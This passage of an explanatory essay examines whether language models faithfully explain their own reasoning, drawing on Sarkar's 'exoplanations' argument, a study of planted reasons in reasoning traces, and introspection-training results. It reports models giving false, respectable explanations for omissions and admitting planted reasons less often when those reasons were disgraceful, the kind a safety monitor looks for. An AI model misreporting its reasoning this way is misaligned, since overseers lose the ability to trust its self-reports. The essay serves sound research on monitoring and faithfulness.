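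If readers can question the model after a run, nobody has to predict what each reader will want to know. A general question such as "What in the prompt did most to change your answer?" would help reveal influences that a reader hasn't thought of, and an automated monitor could ask it after every run. But the answer would come too late if the model was an agent that had already deleted someone's files.

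The larger difficulty is that the answers might not be true. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that they would not even be explanations. When we ask a model why it gave an answer, producing the reply is "simply another execution of the language model". The model does not examine the process that led to the answer. If the later run has no information about that process, the reply can reflect it only by luck. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations", because they come from outside the thing they seem to explain.

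Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had checked by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and received assurances that they were.

Sarkar's argument depends on the "if". A transformer that continues the same conversation can draw on activations from the earlier text, including the question, so some information about how it reached its answer may be available. A person who explains a decision is also using their brain a second time. Sarkar does establish that we can't automatically trust a later explanation. We have to test whether it reflects the earlier process, as we would with a person's explanation. People do badly on some of these tests too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons that could not have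 caused their choices.

The objection also matters less to some readers than to others. Sarkar points out that someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula mainly needs to know what the formula does, not how the model came up with it. Likewise, our user and the grader can judge a later argument about silver on its merits, and only the monitor needs that argument to describe how the model actually reasoned.

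### How accurately do models describe themselves?

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested follow-up questions directly. They gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each chosen because one item almost always appeared in the answers. Then they planted a reason for omitting that item at the start of the model's trace. Some reasons were plausible, for example that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, for example that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

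The planted reasons usually worked. Einstein and the other expected items had appeared in over 99% of lists, but now appeared in between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" These are the shares of replies that gave the planted reason as the model's own:

| | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
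| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Otherwise the models typically offered some respectable alternative, such as wanting a variety of fields.

The rates are probably somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question after every run, including those where the item was still on the list. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of the runs with a plausible reason. Counting only the runs where it dropped the item could raise the rate from 35.3% to about 63% at most (35.3 ÷ 56.4). For extreme reasons, the same correction raises the rate only from 5% to at most 7%.

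Sarkar's objection doesn't easily explain these results. The reason was written out in the trace, and at least one reply referred to it as part of the model's private thinking, so the later run could evidently read it. Qwen3-235B gave plausible reasons far more often than extreme ones, which suggests that it could often report the reason but did so less when the reason was disgraceful, the kind a safety monitor is looking for.

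Models describe their own choices more accurately when trained to do so. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for each attribute, then asked them in a separate conversation how heavily they weighted each one. The reports correlated with the true weights at about r = 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for another, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 on new subjects. A correlation of 0.75 means the reports account for about 56% of the variation in the weights (0.75²), so they are informative but far from exact.

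The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and untrained versions of the models failed to guess them. They also couldn't have worked them out from their own earlier choices, which were not in the conversation. But they may have learned facts about themselves during training, such as "I care a lot about price", and later recalled them without examining how they decide. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer because its developers taught it to, rather than because it has inspected its own design.

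For a monitor, a fact the model recalls about itself would often be good enough. "I tend to go along with professors" is useful however the model came to know it. It is less useful for explaining one unusual answer, since the model might recall its general tendency when something else caused that answer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports mixed results from tests of whether models have better information about themselves than outsiders have. A model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But when researchers asked models which sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers did.

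*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a test that bears more directly on Sarkar's objection. The test is whether a model uses some of the same internal computation to make a decision and to report on it. If it does, the second run has a real connection with the first. During training, the models learned to make good decisions long before they could report faithfully on how they made them, and the ability to report then appeared quite suddenly.

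Supervisors can check some of a model's answers about itself by deleting the professor's remark and running the model again. Doing this for a sample of questions shows how often the model is right. A good record would give them some reason to believe its answers to questions they can't check, such as how it got from the remark to steel. But if developers also train the model on the questions they can check, it may become accurate on those without improving on the rest.
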